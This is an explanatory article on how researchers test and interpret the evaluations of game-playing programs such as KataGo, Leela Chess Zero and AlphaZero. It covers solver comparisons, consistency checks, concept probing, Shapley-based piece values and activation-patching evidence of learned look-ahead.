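Using a strong network and 500 visits per move, KataGo played matches against the solver from 126 positions taken from perfectly played games, and it won 90.8% of the games it should have won. The original 22 problems were harder, and with 100 visits KataGo found a correct move in about 74% of them. As the number of visits increased, the success rate first rose and then fell.

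In one problem, White has a single winning move. KataGo's search put White's chance of winning below 40% after every move, including that one, even with more than 200,000 visits. In another problem, several moves win and others lose, but KataGo gave both kinds a high chance of winning. It chose a winning move after a short search and a losing one after a longer search.

These problems are deliberately difficult. Half a point is the smallest possible winning margin, so a program can judge the territory almost perfectly and still give the wrong winner. The high error rate shows that a superhuman program can be wrong even when most of the board is settled and a solver can prove the answer, but the rate doesn't apply to Go positions in general.

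## Does the system agree with itself?

A solver can check scores in Connect Four or a four-piece chess ending, but not in an ordinary chess middlegame. Contradictions between scores can still reveal errors there. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela this way on hundreds of thousands of positions.

### Finding an error without knowing the answer

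A consistency check compares a program's scores for two positions that must have the same game-theoretic value, even if that value is unknown. For example, in a chess position with no pawns and no castling rights, the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction, so rotating the board by 90 degrees doesn't change the position's value. If a program scores the original at +0.7 and the rotated version at +0.1, at least one score is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

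The check also gives a minimum size for the error. If a and b are the two scores and V is the value the positions share, then

|a − V| + |b − V| ≥ |a − b|

The larger error is therefore at least half the difference between the scores, or 0.3 in this example.

People usually read a score such as +0.7 as an estimate made under uncertainty, since a position's game-theoretic value is always −1, 0 or +1. Even as estimates, the two boards' scores should be the same, because any plan that works on one board works on the other.

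Passing a check is weak evidence of accuracy, because both scores can be wrong by the same amount. If KataGo misjudges a ring-shaped group, it may well misjudge the mirror image too. A check also depends on the two positions really being equal. The rules of chess guarantee this for rotated boards without pawns. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan et al., 2022) uses altered Go positions, and a person or a stronger program has to confirm that the changes don't matter.

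### Four checks on Leela

Fluri and colleagues had Leela search 400 nodes per position, where each node is a position evaluated by the network. They considered this enough for superhuman play. They used the search score of the best move as the position's score.

Three of the checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The first swaps the players' sides, so that the player to move faces the same problem with the other colour. The second plays a forced move, the only legal one, which can't change the value of the game. The third plays the move Leela recommends, which shouldn't change the score if that move is best. The last check used 200,000 random positions without pawns, in which both players had the same four pieces. The researchers rotated or reflected each board in seven ways and recorded the largest difference in score.

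| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

A difference of 0.05 is 2.5 percentage points of expected score, which few players would care about. A difference of 0.5 is 25 points, and it occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 pawnless positions. Leela is usually consistent, with rare but serious exceptions. In one position from a master-level game, it recommended a rook move and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force mate.

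The pawnless boards have the highest failure rate partly because the researchers counted a failure whenever the largest of several differences exceeded 0.05, which happens more often than a single difference exceeding 0.05. Training also did little to teach the network this symmetry, since pawns break it in most training positions.

The very low rate for swapped sides is probably due more to Leela's design than to what it learned. Its input describes the board from the point of view of the player to move, so swapping the sides leaves the input almost unchanged.

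Recommended moves failed about three times as often as forced moves at the lowest threshold. A plausible reason is that when a program picks the best-looking of thirty moves, it tends to pick one it has overrated, and the search after the move then corrects the score. Forced moves avoid this bias because the program has no alternatives to choose from.

The researchers repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. The first row uses a single node, which means no search, so it describes the network alone.

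| Search nodes | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

Searching the first hundred nodes removes most of the large failures, and progress is slower after that. Going from 400 nodes to 3,200 cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold, so each doubling of the search removed about 31% to 47% of the remaining failures, on average.

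Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare errors, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them deliberately. They started with 1,000 random pawnless boards, kept those whose scores changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees, and combined and altered them over up to 20 generations. At 1,600 nodes, this search found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards, compared with 0.05% in a random search of the same size. It found fewer differences above 0.05 (about 9% of boards, compared with 15%) because it was selecting for large ones.

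Stockfish 15.1 also scored positions inconsistently, even when using its hand-written evaluation, a formula that people can read. The researchers ran the same checks on it, allowing it enough search to match Leela's strength. Swapping sides changed its score by more than 0.05 in 16.4% of positions. They warn against comparing this directly with Leela's 0.4%, because Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as a win is likely enough, which inflates the differences. When they cut Stockfish's search to 81,000 nodes, its failure rate on rotated and reflected boards rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Much of its consistency therefore came from the search.

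Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these checks on newer Leela networks, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### Consistent with perfect play, or with its own play?

The recommended-move check assumes that a score estimates the result of best play, in which case playing the best move leaves it unchanged. But training makes the raw score an estimate of the program's own average result, and that calls for a different rule:

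v(s) = sum over a of p(a) × [−v(f(s,a))]

Here p(a) is the probability that the program plays move a. Under this rule, a score can jump after a good move without any error, because the earlier score accounts for the chance that the program misses the move. Some of the failures at one search node may therefore not be errors.

The same goes for rotated boards. If Leela plays a position worse on the rotated board, its average results there are worse, so two different scores could both be right about its own play. But most people want to know about the position itself, and at most one of the scores can be right about that.

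### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of chess puzzles where this distinction matters. They studied the policy head of a Leela network with 15 transformer layers. To find out what the network would play if it stopped at a given layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the policy head. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a set of move probabilities for every layer.

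In some puzzles, the right move has the highest probability at a middle layer but not at the last. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They selected 8,648 from a database of about 900,000, keeping only those where the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the first had been played. The effect also appeared in four other Leela networks.

Fifteen layers give fifteen chances to pick the right move, so some of these early solutions could be luck. But the researchers also found signs of learned look-ahead in most of the forgotten puzzles they could test, and 63.4% of the solutions lasted until the final step of the last layer.

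In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the overruled solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the final choice is a quiet move instead. The researchers calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would raise or lower Stockfish 8's terms for king safety and threats. The last few layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift is probably sensible in ordinary games, where most sacrifices fail.

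To test whether this caution was responsible, the researchers changed the network's internal activity directly, a technique called steering. They found the direction of change at the second-to-last layer that would make the final policy respond less to the opponent's threats, then added a fixed amount of that change on every square. They chose the layer and the amount on a general set of 10,000 puzzles and applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles, leaving out any that appeared in both sets. With steering, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

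On the general set, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Steering in random directions helped much less. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, though the researchers don't describe the exact mechanism. Puzzles usually have forcing solutions, which favour less cautious play, so the same change might make the network play worse in normal games.

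The value head disagreed with the policy head in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. It gave a higher winning chance to the position after the solution than to the position after the policy head's preferred move. The two heads also conflicted in small solved games, where one can follow the conflict move by move.

### One puzzle in numbers

In puzzle 58Ib0, White's rook captures a pawn on g7 with check. Black takes the rook, and White's queen then takes Black's queen on h4. Stockfish puts White about six pawns ahead after the rook move and at least two behind after any other move.

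In the third-to-last layer, the rook move still had a probability of 80.7%. That fell to 50.8% in the next layer and 31.6% in the last. Over the same layers, the probability of retreating the king to f1 rose from 6.2% to 30.4% and then 53.0%, so the policy head chose a losing move.

The value head gave White a 20.0% chance of winning the original position and a 99.5% chance after the rook move. These can't both be right as judgments of the position, since White is free to play the rook move. Stockfish's analysis leaves little doubt that the 20.0% is wrong.

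As a prediction of the network's own play, 20.0% looks more reasonable. Suppose White picks a move at random using the policy head's probabilities. The winning chance is 99.5% after the rook move, 0.9% after the king move, and at most 0.5% after any of the others, which share the remaining 15.4%. The average is

0.316 × 99.5% + 0.530 × 0.9% + 0.154 × (at most 0.5%) ≈ 32%

So the chance that the network plays something else accounts for most of the gap between 99.5% and 20.0%, but leaves 12 points unexplained. The value head's 20.0% would be right for a player who finds the rook move about one time in five, whereas the policy head gives that move a probability of nearly one in three.

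### Is the low score right about Leela's own play?

Sandmann and colleagues did the same calculation for all the forgotten puzzles and for 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The last column of the table is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss.

| Puzzles | Source of the estimate | Win | Draw | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Value head | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | −0.15 |
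| Forgotten | Average over the policy's moves | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% | −0.18 |
| Solved | Value head | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | +0.48 |
| Solved | Average over the policy's moves | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% | +0.54 |

The two estimates are close, although the value head predicts more draws. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the solution, which has an average probability of 16.9% and, once played, an average winning chance of 75.7%. The researchers conclude that the value head has, on the whole, learned the value of the network's own policy.

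However, averages can match even when individual scores don't. Here are the figures for four of the forgotten puzzles that the researchers describe in detail:

| Puzzle | Probability of the solution | Win chance after it | Average over the policy's moves | Value head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58Ib0 | 31.6% | 99.5% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| OOaD1 | 36.0% | 99.3% | 35.8% | 8.3% |
| DsaGi | 12.1% | 97.9% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
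| ANklq | 5.8% | 99.8% | 6.0% | 1.4% |

The value head's estimate is too low in all four puzzles, by as much as 27 points. Since the overall averages differ by only 1.4 points, it must be too high in many other puzzles. These four examples show that the averages can match closely despite large errors in single positions. They were hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate the typical error.

Reading the low scores as correct predictions has a more basic problem. The value head learns from games in which Leela searches before each move. The researchers ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the solution. If Leela reached these positions in training, it would nearly always play the right move. Multiplying 93.1% by the average winning chance after the solution gives a winning chance of roughly 70%, compared with the value head's 21.6%.

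The low scores are thus wrong about both the positions and how the whole program would do from them. They match only how the policy head does without search, and only on average.

The value head trained on games played with search, so its agreement with the policy without search needs explaining. These positions most likely never came up in training, so neither head could learn from them directly. Both heads also read the same final layer. If that layer represents the winning sacrifice only weakly, both outputs will be too pessimistic and will look consistent with each other, even though the value head isn't averaging over the policy's moves. The averages in the appendix can't distinguish this from a value head that does average over those moves. Steering might, because it changes activity that feeds both heads, but the researchers report its effect on moves and not on scores.

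Search corrects most of these errors. With a single node, Leela gets every forgotten puzzle wrong by definition, but it plays the right first move in 53.7% of them with 8 nodes, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. This works because the value head scores the position after the solution much more accurately than the position before it, so the search needs to look only one move ahead to find the better score.

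## How much of the score can human chess concepts account for?

Human concepts account for all of Stockfish 8's score, because the score is a weighted sum of them. No part of AlphaZero's network was built to measure material or king safety, but a formula using such concepts could still give scores close to AlphaZero's. Researchers have mostly studied whether the network holds the information in a concept, and much less is known about whether the score depends on that information.

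### How a probe works

McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as a function that gives every position a number. The number can be just 0 or 1, as for having both bishops, or take many values, as for Stockfish's measure of king safety. They used the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation as concepts and wrote code for 116 more. Stockfish calculates most of its terms separately for each side, with one value for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and blends these two values according to the phase of the game.

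The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of every concept in each. They also ran the positions through AlphaZero's network, without search, and recorded the numbers that each layer produced. For one concept and one layer, they then fitted a linear probe:

ĉ = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 numbers that the layer produces for a position, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and ĉ is the probe's estimate of the concept. The fit chooses w and b to minimize the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty pushes most weights to zero, which makes the probe sparse. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the weighted sum into a probability. The researchers tested each probe on positions not used to fit it, and repeated this for every layer and for many checkpoints.

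The researchers kept the probes simple because a powerful probe could compute king safety directly from the positions of the pieces, so its success wouldn't be evidence of what AlphaZero computes. Even a simple probe can do this for an easy concept such as the number of pawns. As controls, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board input and to a network with random weights. Only a better result from the trained network than from both controls suggests that the network learned to compute something related to the concept.

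### What the probes found

From layer 10 on, probes of the trained network predicted Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75. This measure compares the probe's errors with the variation in the concept:

r² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the concept)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. At 0.75, the typical error is half the concept's standard deviation. If Stockfish's totals had a standard deviation of two pawns, for example, the probe would typically be wrong by one pawn. So AlphaZero, which learned without human advice, holds much of the information in Stockfish's human-written formula. Material became predictable early in training and subtler concepts later, and a second training run gave similar results.

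The probe predicts Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's internal activity without using the value head, so its result does not show that human concepts explain 75% of AlphaZero's score.

The probe's largest errors occur in positions where a queen is about to be captured. If White's queen is undefended and Black is about to take it, Stockfish's sum still counts the queen, so it may show White well ahead. AlphaZero's value head has to predict the result of the game, so its network probably treats the queen as already lost. A probe that reads this network would then predict a much lower score for White than Stockfish's sum.

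Even beginners understand that a queen under attack may be lost, so such errors aren't evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge that humans lack. At least some of the gap between AlphaZero's scores and the human terms therefore exists because the scores predict the future while the terms describe the present board.

### Predicting the score from concepts

In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value head's output from the concepts:

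v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

Here c lists the values of the concepts in a position, and w gives each concept a weight. The tanh function, which is also the last step of the value head, makes each further advantage count for less. If a pawn has a weight of 0.2, an extra pawn in an otherwise level position gives a score of 0.20. An extra queen, worth nine pawns, gives 0.95, and adding an extra rook raises the score only to 0.99.

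When c contains only the difference in the number of each type of piece, each weight measures that piece's average value according to the value head. These weights settled near the conventional piece values after about 128,000 training steps. When c contains Stockfish's broader terms instead, material becomes important first, and mobility and king safety gain weight later. Kramnik had the same impression from watching the checkpoints play.

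The preprint of the study gives neither an r² nor an average error for this fit, so the share of AlphaZero's score that these concepts account for is unknown. The weights don't show how good the fit is, because a poor fit can still produce sensible piece values. For example, a formula that only counts pieces gives the same score to every position with equal material, even if its weights are right on average.

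The missing figure would be easy to calculate for Leela, whose networks are public. It would be most useful to fit both the formula above and a more flexible model that can combine the same concepts in complicated ways. Suppose the formula explained 70% of the variance in the raw score and the flexible model explained 80%. The additional 10% would then come from interactions between the concepts, and the remaining 20% would depend on something missing from the list. Balanced positions would need a separate figure, because an extra queen is so easy to account for that lopsided positions could make any formula look accurate.

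Even a close fit wouldn't show how much each concept contributes. The side with more pieces usually has more moves too, so material and mobility tend to increase together. A regression can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on its predictions. Part of the apparent rise in mobility's weight during training could come from such a shift.

### Does an accurate probe mean that the network uses the concept?

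McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes find correlations, not causes. The network may hold information that it doesn't use to compute its score, or it may hold something else that tends to accompany the concept. This is especially a problem for Stockfish's total, because material makes up so much of it that a probe could predict the total fairly well from a network that tracked only material.

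The penalty on the weights also makes the results less certain, because it favours concepts that a few of the layer's numbers capture. A probe may miss a concept that the network spreads over thousands of them. Stockfish 8 is also an arbitrary standard, as the researchers acknowledge. Its developers chose and tuned its terms to suit their program, which AlphaZero then beat. When a probe for king safety does badly, the network may not account for king safety, or it may evaluate it better than Stockfish does.

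In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson tested how well a probe's accuracy reflects a concept's importance. They studied the neural network of Stockfish 15.1, which is much smaller than AlphaZero's and learns from a fixed set of positions instead of self-play. For each of six concepts, they removed every position containing the concept from the training data and trained a network on the rest. Each network then played 9,000 games against one trained on the full data.

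| Concept removed from the training data | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

Probes detected the pair of bishops and the pair of knights almost equally well, but removing the bishops weakened the network twice as much as removing the knights. Across all six concepts, the accuracy of a linear probe had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss in strength. With only six concepts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, so this is weak evidence of any relationship. The loss in strength had a higher correlation, 0.92, with the drop in a neural-network probe's accuracy between the normal network and the network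 that had never seen the concept.

The same experiment shows that gaps in the training data can change how a network values pieces. The network trained without positions in which only one side had a queen valued the queen at about half a pawn less. A network trained without examples of a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, while one trained without examples of a knight-pair advantage overvalued the second knight. The researchers note that removing positions may also have removed other useful examples, so they can't be sure that the missing concept alone caused each change.

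### Concepts in Hex

Another way to test whether a program uses a concept is to give it a position that it can win only by using that concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined such tests with probes in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They studied 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style program that Andy Jones had trained to play Hex on a nine-by-nine board.

Their nine concepts are patterns that Hex players teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones of one colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the opponent can't separate the stones. Other patterns connect a stone to the edge of the board or mark cells that no longer matter to the result.

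For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern. As a stricter control than a comparison with the raw input, they moved every cell to a new place, using the same rearrangement for every board, and fitted new probes to the network's activity on these scrambled boards. Scrambling keeps all the information but destroys the connections that matter in Hex. The researchers then subtracted the accuracy on scrambled boards from the accuracy on normal ones, to remove any accuracy that didn't depend on the network's knowledge of Hex.

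By this measure, the network had learned the patterns. Probes usually detected a pattern best in the last layers if completing it would win the game, and in the middle layers if it was only a step in a longer plan.

In the playing tests, the opponent attacked a pattern and the program had to give the right reply or lose. By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. Its results began to improve about halfway through training, and they improved earlier with search than with the policy head alone. This order makes sense because the policy head learns to predict what the search will choose. Even before the policy head began to pick the right reply, it gave that reply a higher probability than most other moves.

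These tests are better evidence than probes alone that the program uses a pattern, but in all of them it had to stop an opponent who was about to complete a winning chain. A program that generally blocks such chains could pass many of the tests without recognising each pattern. Lovering and colleagues also didn't alter the network's representation of a pattern to see whether its play would change. They examined its moves rather than its scores, so their results don't show how much a bridge adds to the score of a Hex position.

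### Piece values under different rules

If AlphaZero learns what pieces are worth from its games, then changing the rules should change the values. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained it from scratch on nine variants of chess and on the ordinary game. For each, they let the trained program play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move, then fitted a formula to the results:

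g(s) = tanh(w · d)

Here d contains the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, along with a constant. The fit minimises the squared difference between g and the game's result. Dividing each weight by the pawn weight gives the piece's value in pawns.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
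| Pawns can also move back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to the 3, 3, 5 and 9 that beginners learn. When pawns can move sideways, every other piece is worth 38% to 47% less than in ordinary chess. The simplest explanation is that the pawns became stronger, since the other pieces' values changed little relative to one another. A queen, for example, is worth 3.1 knights in ordinary chess and 3.3 in the variant. AlphaZero also often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns in this variant, which supports this explanation.

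These values describe the results of AlphaZero's games with search, not the output of its value head. The two should be related, because training fits the value head to game results using the same squared error. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as a standard, partly because AlphaZero's games tend to last longer than human ones. They give no margins of error and seem to have trained AlphaZero once for each set of rules, so a small difference, such as the rook's fall from 5.63 to 5.02 when castling is illegal, could be due partly to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the change for sideways pawns, which is much too large and regular.

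### Dividing one score among the pieces

A piece's value in a particular position can be far from its average value. A rook trapped by its own pawns, for example, may be worth less than an active knight. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, October 2025) proposes a way to divide the score of a single position among the pieces on the board. It mainly explains scores from Stockfish 17.1 with search.

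The method starts with a board that contains only the two kings, which has an expected score of 0.5. It adds the other pieces one at a time until the position is complete, and credits each piece with the change in score when it arrives. The result depends on the order of arrival, so the method averages over all possible orders. For n pieces besides the kings, the credit for piece i is

φ(i) = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

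where S runs over every set of the other pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in the set, and f is White's expected score with only those pieces and the kings on the board. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the pieces in S arrive before i. These credits are called Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, and SHAP is a family of methods for estimating them.

In an invented example, White has a rook and a pawn against a bare king. The expected score is 0.5 with neither piece, 0.7 with the pawn alone, and 1.0 with the rook, with or without the pawn. The pawn adds 0.2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 0.1. The rook adds 0.5 if it is added first and 0.3 if it is added second, so its credit is 0.4. The two credits and the starting 0.5 add up to the full score of 1.0.

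The example also shows how people can misread the credits. The pawn has a credit of 0.1, but removing the pawn from the actual position would change nothing. Spinnato warns that a credit is an average over many imagined boards, most of which could never arise from that position.

Still, the credits often match what a chess teacher would point out. In one position, a free white rook gets 0.56 and a hemmed-in black rook only 0.32. In another, a white pawn counts in Black's favour because it blocks White's own attack. The method can't assess the kings, since no engine can score a board without them. It also slows down as pieces are added. Fourteen pieces besides the kings produce 16,384 boards and take about five minutes, while the starting position would produce about a billion boards.

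Spinnato applied the method to Leela in one position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Leela and Stockfish both favoured White, but Stockfish's scores gave White's rook much more weight than Black's queen, while Leela's gave the two similar weight. Two programs can therefore agree on who is ahead while their scores depend on different features of the position. We can't tell from one position how common this is, and nobody seems to have used the method to compare separate training runs of the same program.

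Applying this method to AlphaZero's raw scores would also introduce errors into the credits. A middlegame position with half its pieces missing looks unlike anything in normal self-play, and networks of this type often score rare positions badly.

In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler definition, in which a piece's value is the change in the engine's score when that piece alone is removed. They calculated 12 million such values with Stockfish 17, using positions from grandmaster games played in 2023, and trained a neural network to predict the values without running the engine. Its average error was 0.65 pawns, compared with 0.78 for a network given only the piece's type, colour and square. Information about the rest of the board therefore improved the predictions, but the error was still large, given that removing a pawn typically changed Stockfish's score by about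 1.5 pawns.

The prediction network can give very different values to the same kind of piece on the same square. It gives a black bishop on g7 a value of 4.5 pawns when White's pawns block its diagonal, and 9.5 pawns in another position where it supports an attack. The network that does not use the rest of the board gives both bishops a value of 5.4.

Averaged over all positions and divided by the value of a pawn, the removal values are 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and 5.14 for a queen. The rook and queen values are far below the usual ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because Stockfish now ties its scores to the chance of winning. A player who has lost a knight is already likely to lose, so losing a queen instead can't make the score much worse. The tanh function has the same effect on AlphaZero's score. Tomašev and colleagues' formula includes a tanh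 to allow for this, which may be why it gives the queen a value of 9.5. How much a queen appears to contribute to a score therefore depends on the measurement method as well as the engine.

### Do the concepts survive an unfamiliar opening?

A probe might succeed because the network has learned a general idea, such as control of the centre, or because the network recognises familiar positions in which one side controls the centre. One way to distinguish these explanations is to use Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 shuffled arrangements. Memorised openings are of little use there, but the pieces move as usual.

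In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tried this on a transformer with 270 million weights. The model, which is neither AlphaZero nor Leela, plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search. They fitted probes for six concepts to ordinary positions, then tested them on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

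All the probes became less accurate. The accuracy of one kind of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for a knight on a secure advanced square, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the detailed results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Lomasov and colleagues' conclusion that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. The better probes kept most of their accuracy above 50% in Chess960, which would be surprising if the network had only memorised openings. Some of the drop could also come from the probes. A probe fitted to ordinary positions can pick up clues that happen to accompany a concept there, and it will lose accuracy in Chess960 even if the network represents the concept equally well in both.

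Accuracy also fell with depth in the transformer, from as much as 85% in the early layers to between 50% and 65% at layer 15 of 18. In AlphaZero, Stockfish's total score remained predictable from layer 10 to the end. This difference may have several causes, because the networks differ in design and training and the researchers tested different concepts. One possibility is that the transformer's last layers are used only to choose a move, whereas AlphaZero's must also provide the information its value head uses to produce a score.

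## Can the computation behind a score be traced inside the network?

Probes can't show whether a network uses the information it holds, so researchers also change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes. Suppose a probe detects that White's king is exposed in a position with a raw score of −0.30. If researchers remove the signal that the probe reads and the score rises to −0.05, the score depended on that signal, but if it stays at −0.30, it didn't.

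Nobody seems to have published such a test for AlphaZero's raw score. Researchers have run many on Leela, but nearly always measured the policy head's move probabilities. Leela's two heads share the rest of the network, so these results are indirectly relevant to the score.

### Three ways to change a network

The Leela networks in these studies are transformers with 15 layers. At every layer, each of the 64 squares has its own list of numbers. Attention heads move information between squares. Each head calculates 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information moves from one to the other. Between the attention steps, a small network called an MLP processes each square separately.

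Activation patching uses a position and a slightly altered copy of it. Researchers run the network on the altered position and save its internal numbers. They then run it on the original position, but overwrite the numbers for one square at one layer with the saved ones. If the output changes a lot, it depends on the information held for that square at that layer.

Ablation removes a part of the network by setting its output, or a single attention weight, to zero. It is simpler than patching but cruder, because the later layers may receive values unlike any they received in training, which can change the output even if the removed part contributed little.

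With both methods, researchers still have to work out what the changed numbers mean, and learned sparse features help them do so. To get these features, researchers train a second model to reproduce a layer's output from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Ideally, each feature has one meaning, such as "the opponent has a knight here", and researchers can switch it off to see what happens.

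### Does Leela look ahead without searching?

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether Leela's network looks ahead to future moves before any tree search begins. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning first move. They kept about 22,500 in which Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves in the solution, while a much smaller Leela network gave none of them more than 10%. The opponent's first reply also had to be easy to predict, so that each puzzle had one clear line to look for.

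The researchers also retrained Leela slightly to ignore the seven earlier boards in its input. Changing those boards usually had little effect on Leela's output, but occasionally had a large one, for unclear reasons.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and the third move, White's rook to h4, is checkmate. The researchers altered each puzzle by adding, removing or moving one piece so that the first move no longer worked but the small network's output barely changed. They then patched one square at a time and measured how far the log odds of the right first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), fell.

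In this puzzle, the altered square mattered most in the early layers. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in the late layers it was g6. The averages over all puzzles follow the same pattern. At layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most important remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would cut 50% only to 37%.

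Information on h4 has to reach g6 or the knight's starting square, because the policy head calculates each move's probability from only its starting and destination squares. One attention head, L12H12, seems to carry much of this information. The researchers set to zero one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights, the one that lets the first move's destination take information from the third move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%.

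Dozens of other heads, including 29 for rooks, follow the way a particular piece moves. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and stopped them from carrying information out of that move's destination square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move's destination. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights.

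The network may instead recognise a familiar mating pattern without considering moves in order, since h4 is already an important square in the puzzle. The piece-movement heads are harder to explain this way, because blocking them removes the effects of a piece that hasn't yet reached the square. But the puzzles were specially selected. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the rest. How often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions is unknown.

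If the value head uses the same information, a raw score already includes some calculation of future moves, even without search. Jenner and colleagues didn't test this. They used the value head only to discard altered positions that improved the player's score by more than 0.1. But they note that all the mechanisms they found lie in the part of the network that both heads share.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

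*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to puzzles with longer solutions in the same network. Patching the destination of the fifth move changed the first move's probability in most types of puzzle. Probes could also detect the seventh move (the player's fourth), but with low accuracy.

A future move mattered most when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player's next move went to a different square, and least when the player recaptured on the same square. This pattern held for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. The network may also have separate mechanisms for different goals, since L12H12 mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate and another head, L12H17, mattered more in the others.

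Probes found information about the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the solution, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Patching the destination squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when the squares played no other part in the solution. The network may use the information in a way that patching one square can't reveal, or it may not use it at all.

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle, which left open whether Leela compares several lines. Cruz therefore collected 609 positions in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. One would expect this if the network compares the two lines, though Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

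Cruz found that in one type of seven-move puzzle, the probes' accuracy rose through the network and then dropped sharply at the last layer, which feeds the value head. Cruz suspects that neither head makes much use of the future moves themselves. If look-ahead affects the score, it probably does so through a conclusion, such as that White is winning, rather than through a record of the moves.

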